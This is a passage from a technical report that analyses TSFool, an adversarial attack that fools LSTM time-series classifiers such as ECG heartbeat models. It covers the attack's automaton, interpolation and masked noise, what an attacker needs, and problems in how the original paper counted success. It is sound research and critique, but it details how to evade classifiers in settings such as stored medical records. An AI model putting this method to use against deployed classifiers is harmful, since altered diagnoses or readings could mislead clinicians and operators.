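The classifier from the earlier bisection example shows how choosing a different sample to attack can reduce the change needed. Its label flips when the weighted sum 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ exceeds 2.5. Suppose (0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) belongs to the class below that threshold. The classifier mislabels it because its weighted sum is 2.7. If the nearest correctly labelled series is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3), with a weighted sum of 2.3, the boundary lies halfway between the two, and a change of 0.07 reaches it. The shortest path to the boundary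 from (0, 0, 0, 0) was 0.72.

TSFool interpolates between two series that the classifier assigns to different classes, but their true class may be the same. For example, both may be normal heartbeats, one of which the classifier misclassifies as an infarction. The path between them therefore need not cross a point where the true class changes, as a path from a normal heartbeat to a real infarction must.

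This is a good way to avoid changing a sample's true class, but it doesn't guarantee that the class stays the same. Interpolating between two heartbeats whose peaks fall at different times can still distort them, though choosing the nearest neighbour makes this less likely.

Errors in the dataset's labels are a more awkward problem. If an infarction is labelled as normal and the classifier recognises it correctly, the classifier appears to have misclassified a normal heartbeat. TSFool could then select it as a vulnerable sample, and the path would again run between two real classes. TSFool searches among the series where the classifier and the dataset disagree, which would include many of these errors.

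### Finding series that only the network gets wrong

The attacker has the true labels, so finding the classifier's errors is easy. But some errors are unsurprising because the series looks like the wrong class. TSFool needs errors on series that look typical of their true class.

To explain why such errors exist, Wang and colleagues start from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that data with many measurements often vary in only a few underlying ways. For example, a few numbers, such as the height and width of each wave, might describe most of a 96-point heartbeat. Heartbeats would then lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the 96-dimensional space.

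A neural network learns a compressed description of each series and uses it to separate the classes, while people judge a series by its visible shape. Two series can therefore look alike to a person but be far apart in the network's description. Wang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for adversarial examples.

TSFool searches for these mismatches with a second model that imitates the network's predictions but groups series by their measured values. A series is a vulnerable sample if the second model labels it correctly and the network doesn't.

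The imitation learns only from the network's outputs, but it can be right where the network is wrong because it groups similar series together. Suppose ten normal heartbeats have almost the same values, and the network labels nine of them correctly and one as an infarction. A model that treats all ten alike will tend to give them all the majority label, normal.

Pooling also makes TSFool more likely to find isolated errors than systematic ones. If the network mislabelled nine of the ten, the second model would probably mislabel all ten, and none would qualify.

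### The weighted automaton

The second model is a weighted automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a table of probabilities for moving between them after each input. Researchers had already extracted automata from recurrent networks for other purposes. Okudono, Waga and colleagues explain in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) that an automaton lets researchers analyze the network's internal transitions, and that it is usually smaller and takes less computation to run.

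TSFool adapts the method of Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, which forms the states from the network's step-by-step predictions. Wang and colleagues changed how the automaton reads its input, because a measurement can take any value, while an automaton needs a limited set of symbols. They build it as follows:

1. Divide the range of measured values into small intervals, and replace each measurement with its interval. The intervals are narrow compared with the typical difference between neighbouring measurements.
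2. Run the network on the whole test set and record its output after every time step. Outputs with the same ranking of labels and roughly the same confidence form one state.
3. For each interval, count how often a measurement in it took the network from one state to another, and convert the counts to probabilities.
4. For each state, record how often the network's output there favoured each label, and convert these counts to probabilities too.

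By default, the code from Wang and colleagues uses the top two labels and divides confidence into 30 levels. If the network gives "normal" 0.81 and "infarction" 0.19, the state is "normal" first at level 24 and "infarction" second at level 5, since 0.81 × 30 is 24.3 and 0.19 × 30 is 5.7, both rounded down.

Wang and colleagues work through an example with an automaton of three states (s₀, s₁ and s₂), two labels and a series of three measurements, each in a different interval. Each cell in the table below gives the probabilities of moving to s₀, s₁ and s₂, except in the last column, which gives the probabilities of the two labels.

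| Current state | First interval | Second interval | Third interval | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | (1/4, 0, 3/4) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | (0, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| s₁ | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1/4, 3/4) | (0, 1) |
| s₂ | (0, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | (3/4, 1/4) |

The automaton starts in s₀ with certainty, so the first measurement leaves it in the three states with probabilities (1/4, 0, 3/4). For the second measurement, each state's row counts in proportion to the probability of being in that state:

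1/4 × (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) + 3/4 × (1/2, 1/2, 0) = (7/16, 7/16, 1/8).

The third measurement works the same way:

7/16 × (0, 1, 0) + 7/16 × (0, 1/4, 3/4) + 1/8 × (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) = (1/32, 39/64, 23/64).

The last column turns these into probabilities for the labels:

1/32 × (1/2, 1/2) + 39/64 × (0, 1) + 23/64 × (3/4, 1/4) = (73/256, 183/256).

These are about 0.29 and 0.71, so the automaton predicts the second label. If that is the true label and the network predicts the first, the series is a vulnerable sample.

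The rows of zeros in the table mark combinations of state and interval that never occurred in the data. Small datasets leave many such gaps. ECG200's 100 test heartbeats, each with 96 values, give 9,600 transitions. Two labels and 30 levels of confidence produce about 30 states, so each interval needs a table of 900 probabilities, and ten intervals would need 9,000. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) tries to fix this sparsity for language tasks and to make automata more sensitive to context.

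Each state of the automaton records only the network's current ranking and confidence. Two heartbeats that reach the same ranking and confidence by different routes therefore share a state, even if their hidden states in the network differ. The automaton can disagree with the network because it has lost this information, and still be right by chance.

Zhang and colleagues wanted an automaton that approximates the network accurately, but TSFool also needs some inaccuracy, because a perfect copy would repeat all of the network's errors and leave nothing to select. The width of the intervals therefore has to be chosen carefully. An attacker could more directly calculate the camouflage coefficient of every series the network mislabels and keep those with low values.

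The automaton's selection doesn't always produce good camouflage. On two of the ten UCR datasets, the average camouflage coefficient of TSFool's series was above 1.

### How many errors qualify

TSFool starts from few series. By default, its code pairs each vulnerable sample with one target and makes 20 altered series from each pair. If Wang and colleagues kept these defaults, dividing the number of altered series they report by 20 gives the number of pairs. The number of unaltered series that the network misclassifies can be calculated from its clean accuracy.

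| Dataset | Test series | Network errors | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 900 | 224 | 36 |
| DistalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup | 139 | 30 | 7 |
| DistalPhalanxOutlineCorrect | 276 | 74 | 33 |
| ECG200 | 100 | 26 | 7 |
| GunPoint | 150 | 10 | 4 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 1,029 | 36 | 17 |
| MiddlePhalanxOutlineAgeGroup | 154 | 55 | 3 |
| MiddlePhalanxOutlineCorrect | 291 | 105 | 20 |
| ProximalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup | 205 | 21 | 7 |
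| ProximalPhalanxOutlineCorrect | 291 | 62 | 27 |
| AtrialFibrillation | 15 | 3 | 1 |

On the ten UCR datasets, the automaton kept 161 of 643 errors, or a quarter. The share ranged from 3 of 55 on MiddlePhalanxOutlineAgeGroup to 17 of 36 on ItalyPowerDemand. All 20 altered series for AtrialFibrillation come from a single pair.

Wang and colleagues also ran other attacks on the targets TSFool had selected, which helps separate the effect of choosing those targets from the effect of how TSFool changes them. The average coefficient for FGSM fell from about 1.1 on all test series to 0.90 on the targets, so choosing targets can improve the camouflage of an unrelated attack. For HopSkipJump, it stayed at about 0.87.

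The same comparison gives little evidence that these targets are easy to perturb. HopSkipJump, which searches for small changes, perturbed the targets by an average of about 5.2% of the data's range of values, compared with about 4.1% across all test series.

### The study with 65 volunteers

To check whether the coefficient matches what people see, Wang and colleagues asked 65 volunteers, aged 18 to 60, to compare plots of heartbeats from ECG200. The first test had seven questions, each showing one series made by TSFool in two plots, one with heartbeats from its true class and one with heartbeats from the class the network had mistaken it for. The volunteers chose the plot where the series fitted better.

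The second test also had seven questions. Each showed two altered versions of the same heartbeat, one made by TSFool and one by PGD, and the volunteers chose the version that fitted the true class better. The average coefficient on this dataset was 0.63 for TSFool and 0.97 for PGD. The table gives the votes.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test: true class | 20 | 13 | 55 | 37 | 47 | 55 | 31 | 258 |
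| First test: wrong class | 41 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 8 | 28 | 164 |
| First test: neutral | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 33 |
| Second test: TSFool | 54 | 58 | 51 | 57 | 58 | 60 | 58 | 396 |
| Second test: PGD | 10 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 45 |
| Second test: neutral | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

In the first test, more volunteers chose the true class for five of the seven series. This is weak evidence that a low coefficient means good camouflage. If each series were equally likely to go either way, five or more would go to the true class 23% of the time, and the sample is only seven series even though 65 people judged each one. One of the five was nearly a tie, at 31 votes to 28. 48 of the 65 volunteers thought the second series fitted the wrong class better.

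The first test also lacks a baseline for how often volunteers match unaltered heartbeats to their own class. TSFool's 57% would be impressive against a baseline of 60% but poor against one of 95%.

TSFool won all seven questions in the second test, with 87% of the votes, so people found its series more typical than PGD's. But this doesn't show that the coefficient was the reason. PGD's changes on ECG200 were about twice as large, and gradient sign methods tend to leave a sawtooth, which volunteers could have spotted without sensing how far the series lay from a class centre. A fairer test would compare series with high and low coefficients whose changes were equally large and smooth.

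Wang and colleagues did not ask the volunteers in either test whether a series had been tampered with or whether its diagnosis had changed. Han and colleagues had asked their two clinicians the first question. Wang and colleagues report the volunteers' sex and age but not their medical training. ECG200 was also the most favourable of the ten UCR datasets, because TSFool's average coefficient was lowest there.

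### Dependence on existing errors

TSFool needs a series that the classifier already mislabels, because it interpolates towards that series. The LSTMs it attacked mislabelled plenty, but the attack couldn't start against a classifier that made no errors on the attacker's data.

Wang and colleagues' classifiers ranged in accuracy from 64% to 96.5%, which they consider to cover most common cases in practice. If so, an attacker will usually find some errors. Even the most accurate of these networks, on ItalyPowerDemand, made 36 errors. An attacker who finds none could collect more series, but each would need a true label.

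The standard version of TSFool attacks only selected series, a limitation the paper acknowledges. An extended version pairs every test series with its nearest vulnerable sample. The same classifier error can be used to attack many series, so the extended version needs only a few errors, but at least one. The paper recommends the standard version for exposing a system's weaknesses and the extended version for anyone who has to attack particular series.

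Without target selection, the average change on the ten UCR datasets was about twice as large, but the average camouflage coefficient was slightly lower, at 0.78 compared with 0.81. Selecting nearby targets therefore seems to keep the change small, while moving towards a vulnerable sample is enough to give similar camouflage by this measure.

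## Crossing the boundary with interpolation and masked noise: TSFool, 2022–2024

After TSFool pairs a target positive sample with a vulnerable negative sample, it searches the line between them for the decision boundary. It moves the first sample towards the second, stops just short of the boundary, and adds a little noise to cross it. Wang and colleagues presented the final version at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in October 2024, two years after the first preprint.

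### Algorithm 1

Wang and colleagues set out the method in 19 lines of pseudocode, which they call Algorithm 1.

| Lines | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Start an empty list of results, and convert the user's noise setting into a noise size ε. |
| 3–5 | Label every test series with the network and with the automaton, and pick out the vulnerable samples. |
| 6–7 | Take each vulnerable sample in turn and find its target. |
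| 8–9 | Place evenly spaced mixtures on the line between the two series. |
| 10–11 | Label the mixtures with the network. Keep two neighbours, one labelled like the target and the other like the vulnerable sample, as the new ends of the search range. |
| 12–15 | If the two ends are less than ε apart, stop and keep the one that still has the correct label. Otherwise, return to line 9. |
| 16–17 | Make n noisy copies of that series and add them to the results. |
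| 18–19 | Go on to the next vulnerable sample, and return the results at the end. |

Wang and colleagues don't specify how many mixtures line 9 tests. If it tests only the midpoint, the search is ordinary bisection, which takes ten rounds and ten queries to narrow the range to a thousandth of its original size. With nine mixtures, each round narrows the range to a tenth, so the same reduction takes three rounds and 27 queries. Making more queries doesn't necessarily slow the search, because a network can label nine series in one batch.

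Trying several mixtures also helps when the label changes more than once. In the earlier example, the label changed at α = 0.3, changed back at 0.45 and changed again at 0.8. Bisection missed the first crossing, but nine evenly spaced mixtures would reveal all three. The pseudocode has no rule for choosing among the crossings. An attacker who wants a small change should take the one closest to the target.

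A third label could stop the search. Suppose the mixtures near the target get label A, those near the vulnerable sample get B, and those in between get C. No A is next to a B, so no pair of neighbours meets the condition in line 11. Four of the ten UCR datasets in the experiments have three classes, so the code presumably handles this case. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can use the change from A to C.

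### A norm in place of a difference

Wang and colleagues also write the whole perturbation as a formula:

δ = λ‖x_v − x‖ + x_ε.

Here x is the target, x_v is the vulnerable sample and x_ε is the noise. The factor λ is the largest fraction of the way to x_v that the search can go without changing the label.

The formula can't be right as it stands, because the norm ‖x_v − x‖ is a single number. Suppose a series has two measurements, and x_v − x = (0.3, −0.4). The norm is 0.5, so with λ = 0.4 the first term is 0.2, which doesn't show which measurement to raise and which to lower. Interpolation would change the two measurements by 0.4 × (0.3, −0.4) = (0.12, −0.16). The formula should therefore read

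δ = λ(x_v − x) + x_ε.

This is probably only a slip in notation, since Algorithm 1 interpolates between the series themselves.

### Adding masked noise

The four-point example from the discussion of bisection shows what the noise does. The target is x = (0, 0, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) now serves as a vulnerable sample with the same true class. The label flips when the score 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ exceeds 2.5.

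Five halvings narrowed the range to between α = 0.40625 and α = 0.4375. If that is close enough, line 13 keeps the series at the lower end, where every measurement is 0.40625. This series has a score of 2.4375, so it still has the correct label, and the score has to rise by more than 0.0625 to change the label.

Line 16 then builds a noise vector that points in the same direction as the interpolation. If this vector is as long as the remaining gap, 0.03125 per time step, adding all of it would raise the score by 6 × 0.03125 = 0.1875, three times the required amount.

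Before adding the noise, TSFool masks it by setting randomly chosen time steps to zero. If the first step keeps its noise, the score rises by at least 3 × 0.03125 = 0.09375 and the label flips. If the first step loses its noise, all three of the others have to keep theirs, because two of them would bring the score to exactly 2.5. When each step keeps its noise with probability q, the chance of success is

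q + (1 − q)q³.

This is 97.3% for q = 0.9 and 56.3% for q = 0.5. Without a mask, every copy would succeed, but they would all be identical.

The search finds an adversarial example before any noise is added. On the fourth query, the classifier gave the wrong label to the upper end of the range, where every measurement is 0.4375. Adding the unmasked noise to the lower end produces exactly this series, so an attacker who wants only one altered series can submit the upper end without using the noise.

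Line 13 of Algorithm 1 keeps the end of the interpolation range that the network labels correctly, so whether the network mislabels an altered copy depends on how much noise remains after masking. The interpolation therefore doesn't guarantee that the copy will be adversarial, although Wang and colleagues argue that it does. The algorithm also adds the copies to the results without checking their labels. Checking would take one query per copy, and the attacker could then replace any that the network still labels correctly.

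A mask can, by chance, put a copy across the boundary with a smaller change than the straight line needs. If only the first step keeps its noise, the result is (0.4375, 0.40625, 0.40625, 0.40625), which has a score of 2.53 and lies 0.829 from x in the ℓ2 norm. The straight line crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.833. TSFool doesn't look for this tiny gain, but an attacker could submit all the copies and keep the successful one with the smallest change.

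The copies are still nearly identical. In the example, they share an interpolation that moves every measurement by 0.406 and differ only in noise of 0.031 per step. For a heartbeat with 96 values and q = 0.9, the mask keeps the noise at about 86 time steps, and two copies differ at about 17. With q = 0.5, they differ at about 48. Slightly different copies may be useful as extra training data for a more robust classifier, which Wang and colleagues also explore.

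### The default settings

In the notes to their code, Wang and colleagues list the settings that control the altered series:

| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| eps | 0.01 | size of the noise, up to 0.1 |
| N | 20 | altered copies made from each pair |
| P | 0.9 | probability used for the mask |
| C | 1 | targets matched to each vulnerable sample |

The value of eps is apparently scaled to the average difference between neighbouring measurements, rather than given in the data's own units. Wang and colleagues describe 0.1 as the largest noise they allow, and elsewhere define an "imperceptible distance" as a tenth of that average difference, so an eps of 0.1 probably stands for that distance. If neighbouring measurements differ by 0.2 on average, the default noise would then be 0.002 per time step.

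Wang and colleagues varied eps and P on ECG200. They tried nine values of eps from 0 to 0.1, although with eps set to 0, Algorithm 1 as written would never stop, because no distance is less than zero. Raising either setting generally made the perturbation larger and the camouflage worse.

A larger eps also tended to raise the attack success rate, but not steadily. The four-point example suggests why, and the table shows its chance of success for different stopping points, again with noise as long as the remaining gap.

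| Halvings | Remaining range of α | Noise per step | Success, q = 0.9 | Success, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 97.3% | 56.3% |
| 4 | 0.375 to 0.4375 | 0.0625 | 87.5% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.40625 to 0.4375 | 0.03125 | 97.3% | 56.3% |
| 6 | 0.40625 to 0.421875 | 0.015625 | 87.5% | 25.0% |

The chance of success depends on where the boundary lies within the remaining gap. It is two thirds of the way across after four or six halvings, but only a third of the way after three or five, so a masked copy can then lose much of its noise and still reach the boundary. Changing eps changes when the halving stops, which can make the boundary easier or harder to reach.

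### Two meanings of P

Wang and colleagues contradict themselves about what P means. In the paper, they mask time steps "according to a given probability p", which would make P the probability of removing noise. In the notes to the code, they say that a larger P raises the success rate and makes the copies more similar. In the appendix, they also report that success rose with P, and explain that a larger P brings the altered series closer to the vulnerable sample. That can happen only if more noise survives, so P must be the probability of keeping it.

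The size of the success rate supports this reading. In the four-point example, if each step's noise had a 90% chance of being removed, the chance of success would be 10.1%.

For a longer series, suppose the network's output depends about equally on all 96 measurements. A mask that keeps 90% of the noise then moves the series about 90% of the way across the gap, which crosses the boundary unless it lies in the last tenth. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, about 90% of the copies succeed. Wang and colleagues report an average of 88% on the ten UCR datasets with the default settings. If the mask removed 90% of the noise instead, about 10% of the copies should succeed.

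Masks vary most at P = 0.5, so a larger P makes the mask less random only above that value, although the notes also describe this effect without that limit. At P = 0.01, nearly every time step loses its noise, so the copies are again almost identical and most should fail.

### What the attacker needs

TSFool needs no gradients, but it does need a set of series with known true labels from which to pick its pairs.

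The attacker also needs the complete target series before changing any of it, because the right value of α depends on how the network labels the whole mixture. This suits tampering with stored medical records or a finished day of electricity readings, but it rules out altering a live signal that the classifier reads as it arrives.

The search along the line needs only predicted labels, but the automaton needs the network's probabilities after every time step. An attacker with black-box access can get these by submitting longer and longer beginnings of each series, but this takes many queries. The 100 test heartbeats of ECG200 require 100 × 96 = 9,600 queries, or about 1,370 for each of the seven pairs. For comparison, Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump with limits of 1,000 to 20,000 queries per image.

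The settings allow an automaton that uses only the top label and a single level of confidence, so building its states would require only labels (decision-based access). With two classes, though, it would have about two states instead of 30, so it would imitate the network crudely.

If the network accepts only complete series of a fixed length, the attacker needs the network's hidden states and the function that turns them into probabilities. Someone with access to both probably has the model itself and could also compute gradients.

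Wang and colleagues called TSFool a black-box attack in an earlier version of their paper and later settled on the term gray-box. They explain that they focus on the white-box setting because it covers every case. Their released code takes the network itself as input, as a model built in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The code therefore suits developers testing their own classifiers better than outsiders attacking a remote service.

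Most of these requirements come from the automaton. Selecting the vulnerable samples by their camouflage coefficients instead would take one query per test series, plus a short search for each pair, and would need only predicted labels. Wang and colleagues did not test this version.

### Gradients in recurrent networks

Wang and colleagues softened their claim that recurrent networks block gradients. In the earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the chain rule no longer gives the full gradient, but in the published version they wrote that most of the gradient information is not directly available.

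This is hard to reconcile with how researchers train these networks. They use backpropagation through time, which works backwards along the unrolled chain of time steps. The same calculation provides the gradients an attacker needs.

To see why, take the small network from the earlier discussion of vanishing gradients, whose hidden state is a single number:

hₜ = tanh(aₜ), where aₜ = w·hₜ₋₁ + u·xₜ.

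Let J be the loss. The backward pass computes gₜ = ∂J/∂aₜ for every time step, and from these numbers follow both

∂J/∂u = Σ gₜxₜ and ∂J/∂xₜ = u·gₜ.

Training uses the first gradient to adjust the weight u, and FGSM uses the second to change the measurement xₜ. Both gradients come from the same values of gₜ, so anyone who can train the network can also attack it with gradients.

The white-box attacks that Wang and colleagues ran on their own LSTMs support this. They used a public library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and according to their notes, they passed the ordinary PyTorch model directly to it, without special handling of its recurrent loop. FGSM, which computes one gradient per series, took at most 0.0028 seconds per series on the ten UCR datasets, while TSFool averaged 0.023 seconds per altered series.

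Wang and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that unrolling long series takes time and memory. The backward pass has to go through every time step in order and store the hidden states. FGSM took 0.0003 seconds on ItalyPowerDemand, which has 24 values per series, and 0.0028 seconds on GunPoint, which has 150. The attack therefore took about nine times as long on series about six times as long.

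But running the network forwards also takes longer on a longer series, and TSFool must do so for the whole test set and every mixture. The UCR experiments can't show whether gradients become impractical for series with thousands of values, because Wang and colleagues selected only datasets with at most 150 time steps, partly to save time.

A better reason to distrust gradient attacks on recurrent networks is that the gradient, though available, can shrink as it passes back through the time steps, which may mislead an attacker on some networks. This may explain why iFGSM did so badly against the LSTM on PowerCons in Baronov and colleagues' experiments, though it fooled the LSTM on more than 80% of the series in their other two datasets.

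### Multivariate series

FlaAI's *Multi-TSFool*, a second code repository for the same paper, extends the attack to multivariate series. Interpolation works the same way, because the same α can apply to every channel. For example, if one time step has the values (1.0, 4.0) in the target and (2.0, 2.0) in the vulnerable sample, their mixture at α = 0.25 is (1.25, 3.5).

The automaton is harder to extend to more channels. With one channel and ten intervals, it needs ten tables of transition probabilities. With two channels, it would need 100 tables if it treated each combination of intervals as a separate symbol, and those tables would have to be estimated from the same number of observed transitions.

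The size of a change also depends on how one combines the channels. On AtrialFibrillation, which has two channels, Wang and colleagues report an average change of 5.89% of the data's range under ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes), 6.69% under ℓ2 and 8.65% under ℓ∞. Since all 20 altered series probably come from one pair, these averages reflect little more than a single change.

### Attacking every test series

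The extended version changes only the pairing. It starts from each test series and looks for the nearest vulnerable sample.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether the two series must still share a true class, but the attack makes little sense otherwise. Suppose the target is a normal heartbeat, the nearest vulnerable sample is an infarction, and the network labels both "normal". There may then be no boundary between them. The extended version therefore needs at least one vulnerable sample in every class it attacks.

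It also seems to make one altered series per test series instead of 20 copies. The reported success rates fit this. For example, 84.42% on MiddlePhalanxOutlineAgeGroup is 130 of its 154 test series. Each altered series took about 0.050 seconds on average, roughly twice as long as in the standard version, where the time for one search is spread over 20 copies.

Raising the setting C to 3 makes TSFool pair each vulnerable sample with three targets instead of one. This triples the number of pairs, but the second and third targets are at least as far away as the first.

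Both versions depend on the kinds of error the network makes. TSFool can aim for a chosen wrong label only if the network already gives that label to a vulnerable sample of the target's true class. The MiddlePhalanxOutlineAgeGroup dataset has three classes, so there are six ways to mistake one class for another. The standard version apparently found only three vulnerable samples there, so it could cover at most three of the six.

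## How attack success is counted, and what TSFool's results show

Researchers measure attack success rates differently, depending on which series they attack and how they treat those the classifier already mislabels before the attack. These choices can change a rate by more than the gap between two attacks, and they affect most of the results Wang and colleagues report for TSFool.

### Rival success rates

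Li and colleagues divide the number of altered series that the classifier mislabels by the total number of altered series. Baronov and colleagues count every changed prediction as a success, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Karim and colleagues count a success only if the classifier labelled the original series correctly.

The LSTM that Wang and colleagues trained on ECG200 correctly labels 74 of the 100 test heartbeats. The table shows how three hypothetical attacks on it would score.

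| Attack | Errors over all series | Changed predictions | Fooled among the 74 | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Flips every prediction | 74% | 100% | 100% | 48 points |
| Fools the 74 and leaves the 26 wrong | 100% | 74% | 100% | 74 points |

If success is the share of all series misclassified after an attack, an attack that does nothing scores 26%, because the classifier already gets 26 of the 100 heartbeats wrong. The second attack fools the classifier on all 74 heartbeats it had classified correctly, but scores only 74% because it also causes the classifier to get the other 26 right.

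Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, prefers to compare classifiers by how much their accuracy falls under attack. This measure doesn't count existing errors as successes, but an attack still scores lower if it corrects some of them. Kroll found that attacks lowered the accuracy of TS2Vec, a network that learns features without labels, by at most 8%. Li and colleagues report a PGD success rate of 50.8% against a network of the same type. Part of this gap exists because their rate includes existing errors, and the rest probably comes from differences in the attacks and in training.

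For targeted attacks, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) counts a success only if the classifier outputs the chosen label and predicted a different label for the original series. Without the second condition, an attack would count as successful on a series the classifier had already misclassified as the chosen label. With eight classes, a targeted attack is much harder than an untargeted one, which helps explain why Ding and colleagues report a 27.3% success rate against an LSTM as an improvement.

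An attack's success rate also depends on how much it may change a series. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on all five series it is tried on, with changes of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.2 and 0.6. Its success rate is 100% with no limit on the change, 80% with a limit of 0.3 and 40% with a limit of 0.1. A limit on queries also affects the rate, because HopSkipJump finds smaller changes as it makes more queries.

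### The domain perturbation ratio

The usual relative measure of a change divides its norm by the norm of the series, ‖δ‖/‖x‖. Wang and colleagues object that many time series have large values that vary little. They divide instead by the range of values in the test set and call the result the domain perturbation ratio. For a univariate series it is apparently

ρ* = Σ |δₜ| / Σ (maxₜ − minₜ),

where maxₜ and minₜ are the highest and lowest values that any test series has at time step t. Their formula has a norm in the numerator without saying which, but the sum of absolute changes fits their results. With the ℓ2 norm, the 13.91% they report for FGSM on ECG200 would mean that heartbeats differ by only about 0.22 standard deviations at a typical time step.

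If the ranges at the four time steps are 2, 4, 2 and 2, the earlier change of (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0) to the series (1.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.5) gives a ρ* of 0.7/10, or 7%. Dividing by the series' own values instead gives 0.7/5, or 14%. If a sensor added 100 to every reading, the plotted curve would look the same and ρ* would stay at 7%, but the second figure would drop to 0.17%.

The ratio has a weakness of its own. One extreme series in the test set widens the range and makes every change look smaller.

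### The comparison with nine attacks

Wang and colleagues attacked LSTMs on ten UCR datasets with TSFool and nine other methods. Six of the datasets contain outlines of finger bones, so the data is less varied than a reader might expect from ten datasets.

Three of the baselines have not appeared earlier in this report. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes the values that most influence the classifier's output. AutoAttack runs several attacks in turn. For the transfer attack, Wang and colleagues gave the LSTMs series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had altered to fool their ResNet. The table shows the averages over the ten datasets.

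| Attack | Success rate | Perturbation ratio | Seconds per altered series | Camouflage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.12% | 37.13% | 0.0018 | 1.0804 |
| JSMA | 83.53% | 15.06% | 1.0287 | 0.9476 |
| DeepFool | 81.58% | 21.45% | 0.0276 | 1.0107 |
| PGD | 76.84% | 22.71% | 0.1327 | 0.9938 |
| C&W | 69.90% | 5.16% | 3.2016 | 0.9372 |
| AutoAttack | 80.11% | 22.55% | 0.1824 | 0.9745 |
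| Boundary Attack | 79.01% | 3.04% | 9.0399 | 0.8788 |
| HopSkipJump | 83.17% | 3.86% | 12.3068 | 0.8872 |
| Transfer attack | 19.54% | 7.68% | not reported | 1.2010 |
| TSFool | 87.76% | 4.63% | 0.0230 | 0.8147 |

On these averages, TSFool has the highest success rate and the best camouflage. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump make smaller changes but take roughly 400 and 500 times as long. HopSkipJump's average change is smaller than TSFool's on eight of the ten datasets.

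On AtrialFibrillation, TSFool changed the series by an average of 5.89% under ℓ1, seven times as much as HopSkipJump (0.84%). Boundary Attack changed them by only 0.43%, but took 418 seconds per series and succeeded on 10 of the 15 series.

The transfer attack had almost no effect. Its success rate was 19.54%, while the LSTMs mislabel 21.7% of the unmodified test series, averaged in the same way. On ECG200, the LSTM made 27 errors on the altered heartbeats and 26 on the originals. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had shown that their altered series also fool a similar convolutional network, but these results suggest that the series hardly transfer to an LSTM.

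Wang and colleagues also measured the changes on ECG200 with DTW. The average distance between original and altered heartbeats was 0.64 for TSFool and 1.17 for PGD. PGD's larger distance is unsurprising, because its perturbation ratio was about twice TSFool's (9.22% compared with 4.41%). Wang and colleagues left HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack out of this comparison. Those attacks would have been harder to beat, because their changes on ECG200 were only about half the size of TSFool's.

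### Rates that stop at clean accuracy

On the six datasets with two classes, the success rates of the baselines follow an odd pattern. The table leaves out the transfer attack.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Highest baseline rate | Baselines exactly at clean accuracy | TSFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistalPhalanxOutlineCorrect | 73.19% | 73.55% | JSMA, DeepFool, AutoAttack | 93.64% |
| ECG200 | 74.00% | 74.00% | DeepFool, AutoAttack, HopSkipJump | 94.29% |
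| GunPoint | 93.33% | 93.33% | HopSkipJump | 100.00% |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 96.50% | 96.50% | JSMA, DeepFool, HopSkipJump | 83.53% |
| MiddlePhalanxOutlineCorrect | 63.92% | 63.92% | JSMA, DeepFool, AutoAttack | 81.75% |
| ProximalPhalanxOutlineCorrect | 78.69% | 78.69% | JSMA, AutoAttack, HopSkipJump | 85.56% |

Testing eight baselines on six datasets gives 48 attack success rates. Sixteen of these equal the LSTM's clean accuracy to two decimal places, and only one exceeds it, by a single time series.

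This would happen if the attacks flipped every prediction and Wang and colleagues then counted errors over all test series. On ECG200, flipping every prediction would turn 74 correct predictions into errors and 26 errors into correct predictions, for a reported rate of 74%. Wang and colleagues don't describe their counting this way, so this is an inference from their numbers.

Two other explanations fit less well. If the attacks had pushed each series away from its true label, the 26 mislabelled heartbeats would have tended to stay wrong, and the rates could have reached 100%. If Wang and colleagues had counted only series that the LSTM first labelled correctly, but divided by all test series, no success rate could exceed clean accuracy. FGSM's rate did on DistalPhalanxOutlineCorrect, with 203 errors when the LSTM had labelled only 202 series correctly.

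The four datasets with three classes also support the inference. An attack on these can change a wrong prediction to the other wrong label, so the success rate can exceed clean accuracy, and 27 of the 32 baseline rates do.

The attack library makes such a mix-up easy. According to Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation, FGSM and AutoAttack use the model's predictions as the labels to move away from unless the user supplies the true ones. The documentation doesn't specify the default for HopSkipJump. Holistic AI's library has a version of HopSkipJump that also uses the predictions by default, as shown in *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*. In their code notes, Wang and colleagues list the settings for each attack but don't say whether they supplied the true labels.

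### Evidence against the inference

Wang and colleagues also ran the baselines on the targets that TSFool selected. The LSTM labels all of these targets correctly, so an attack that flips every prediction would succeed on all of them. The best baseline, AutoAttack, averaged 84.29%, and HopSkipJump averaged 83.22%.

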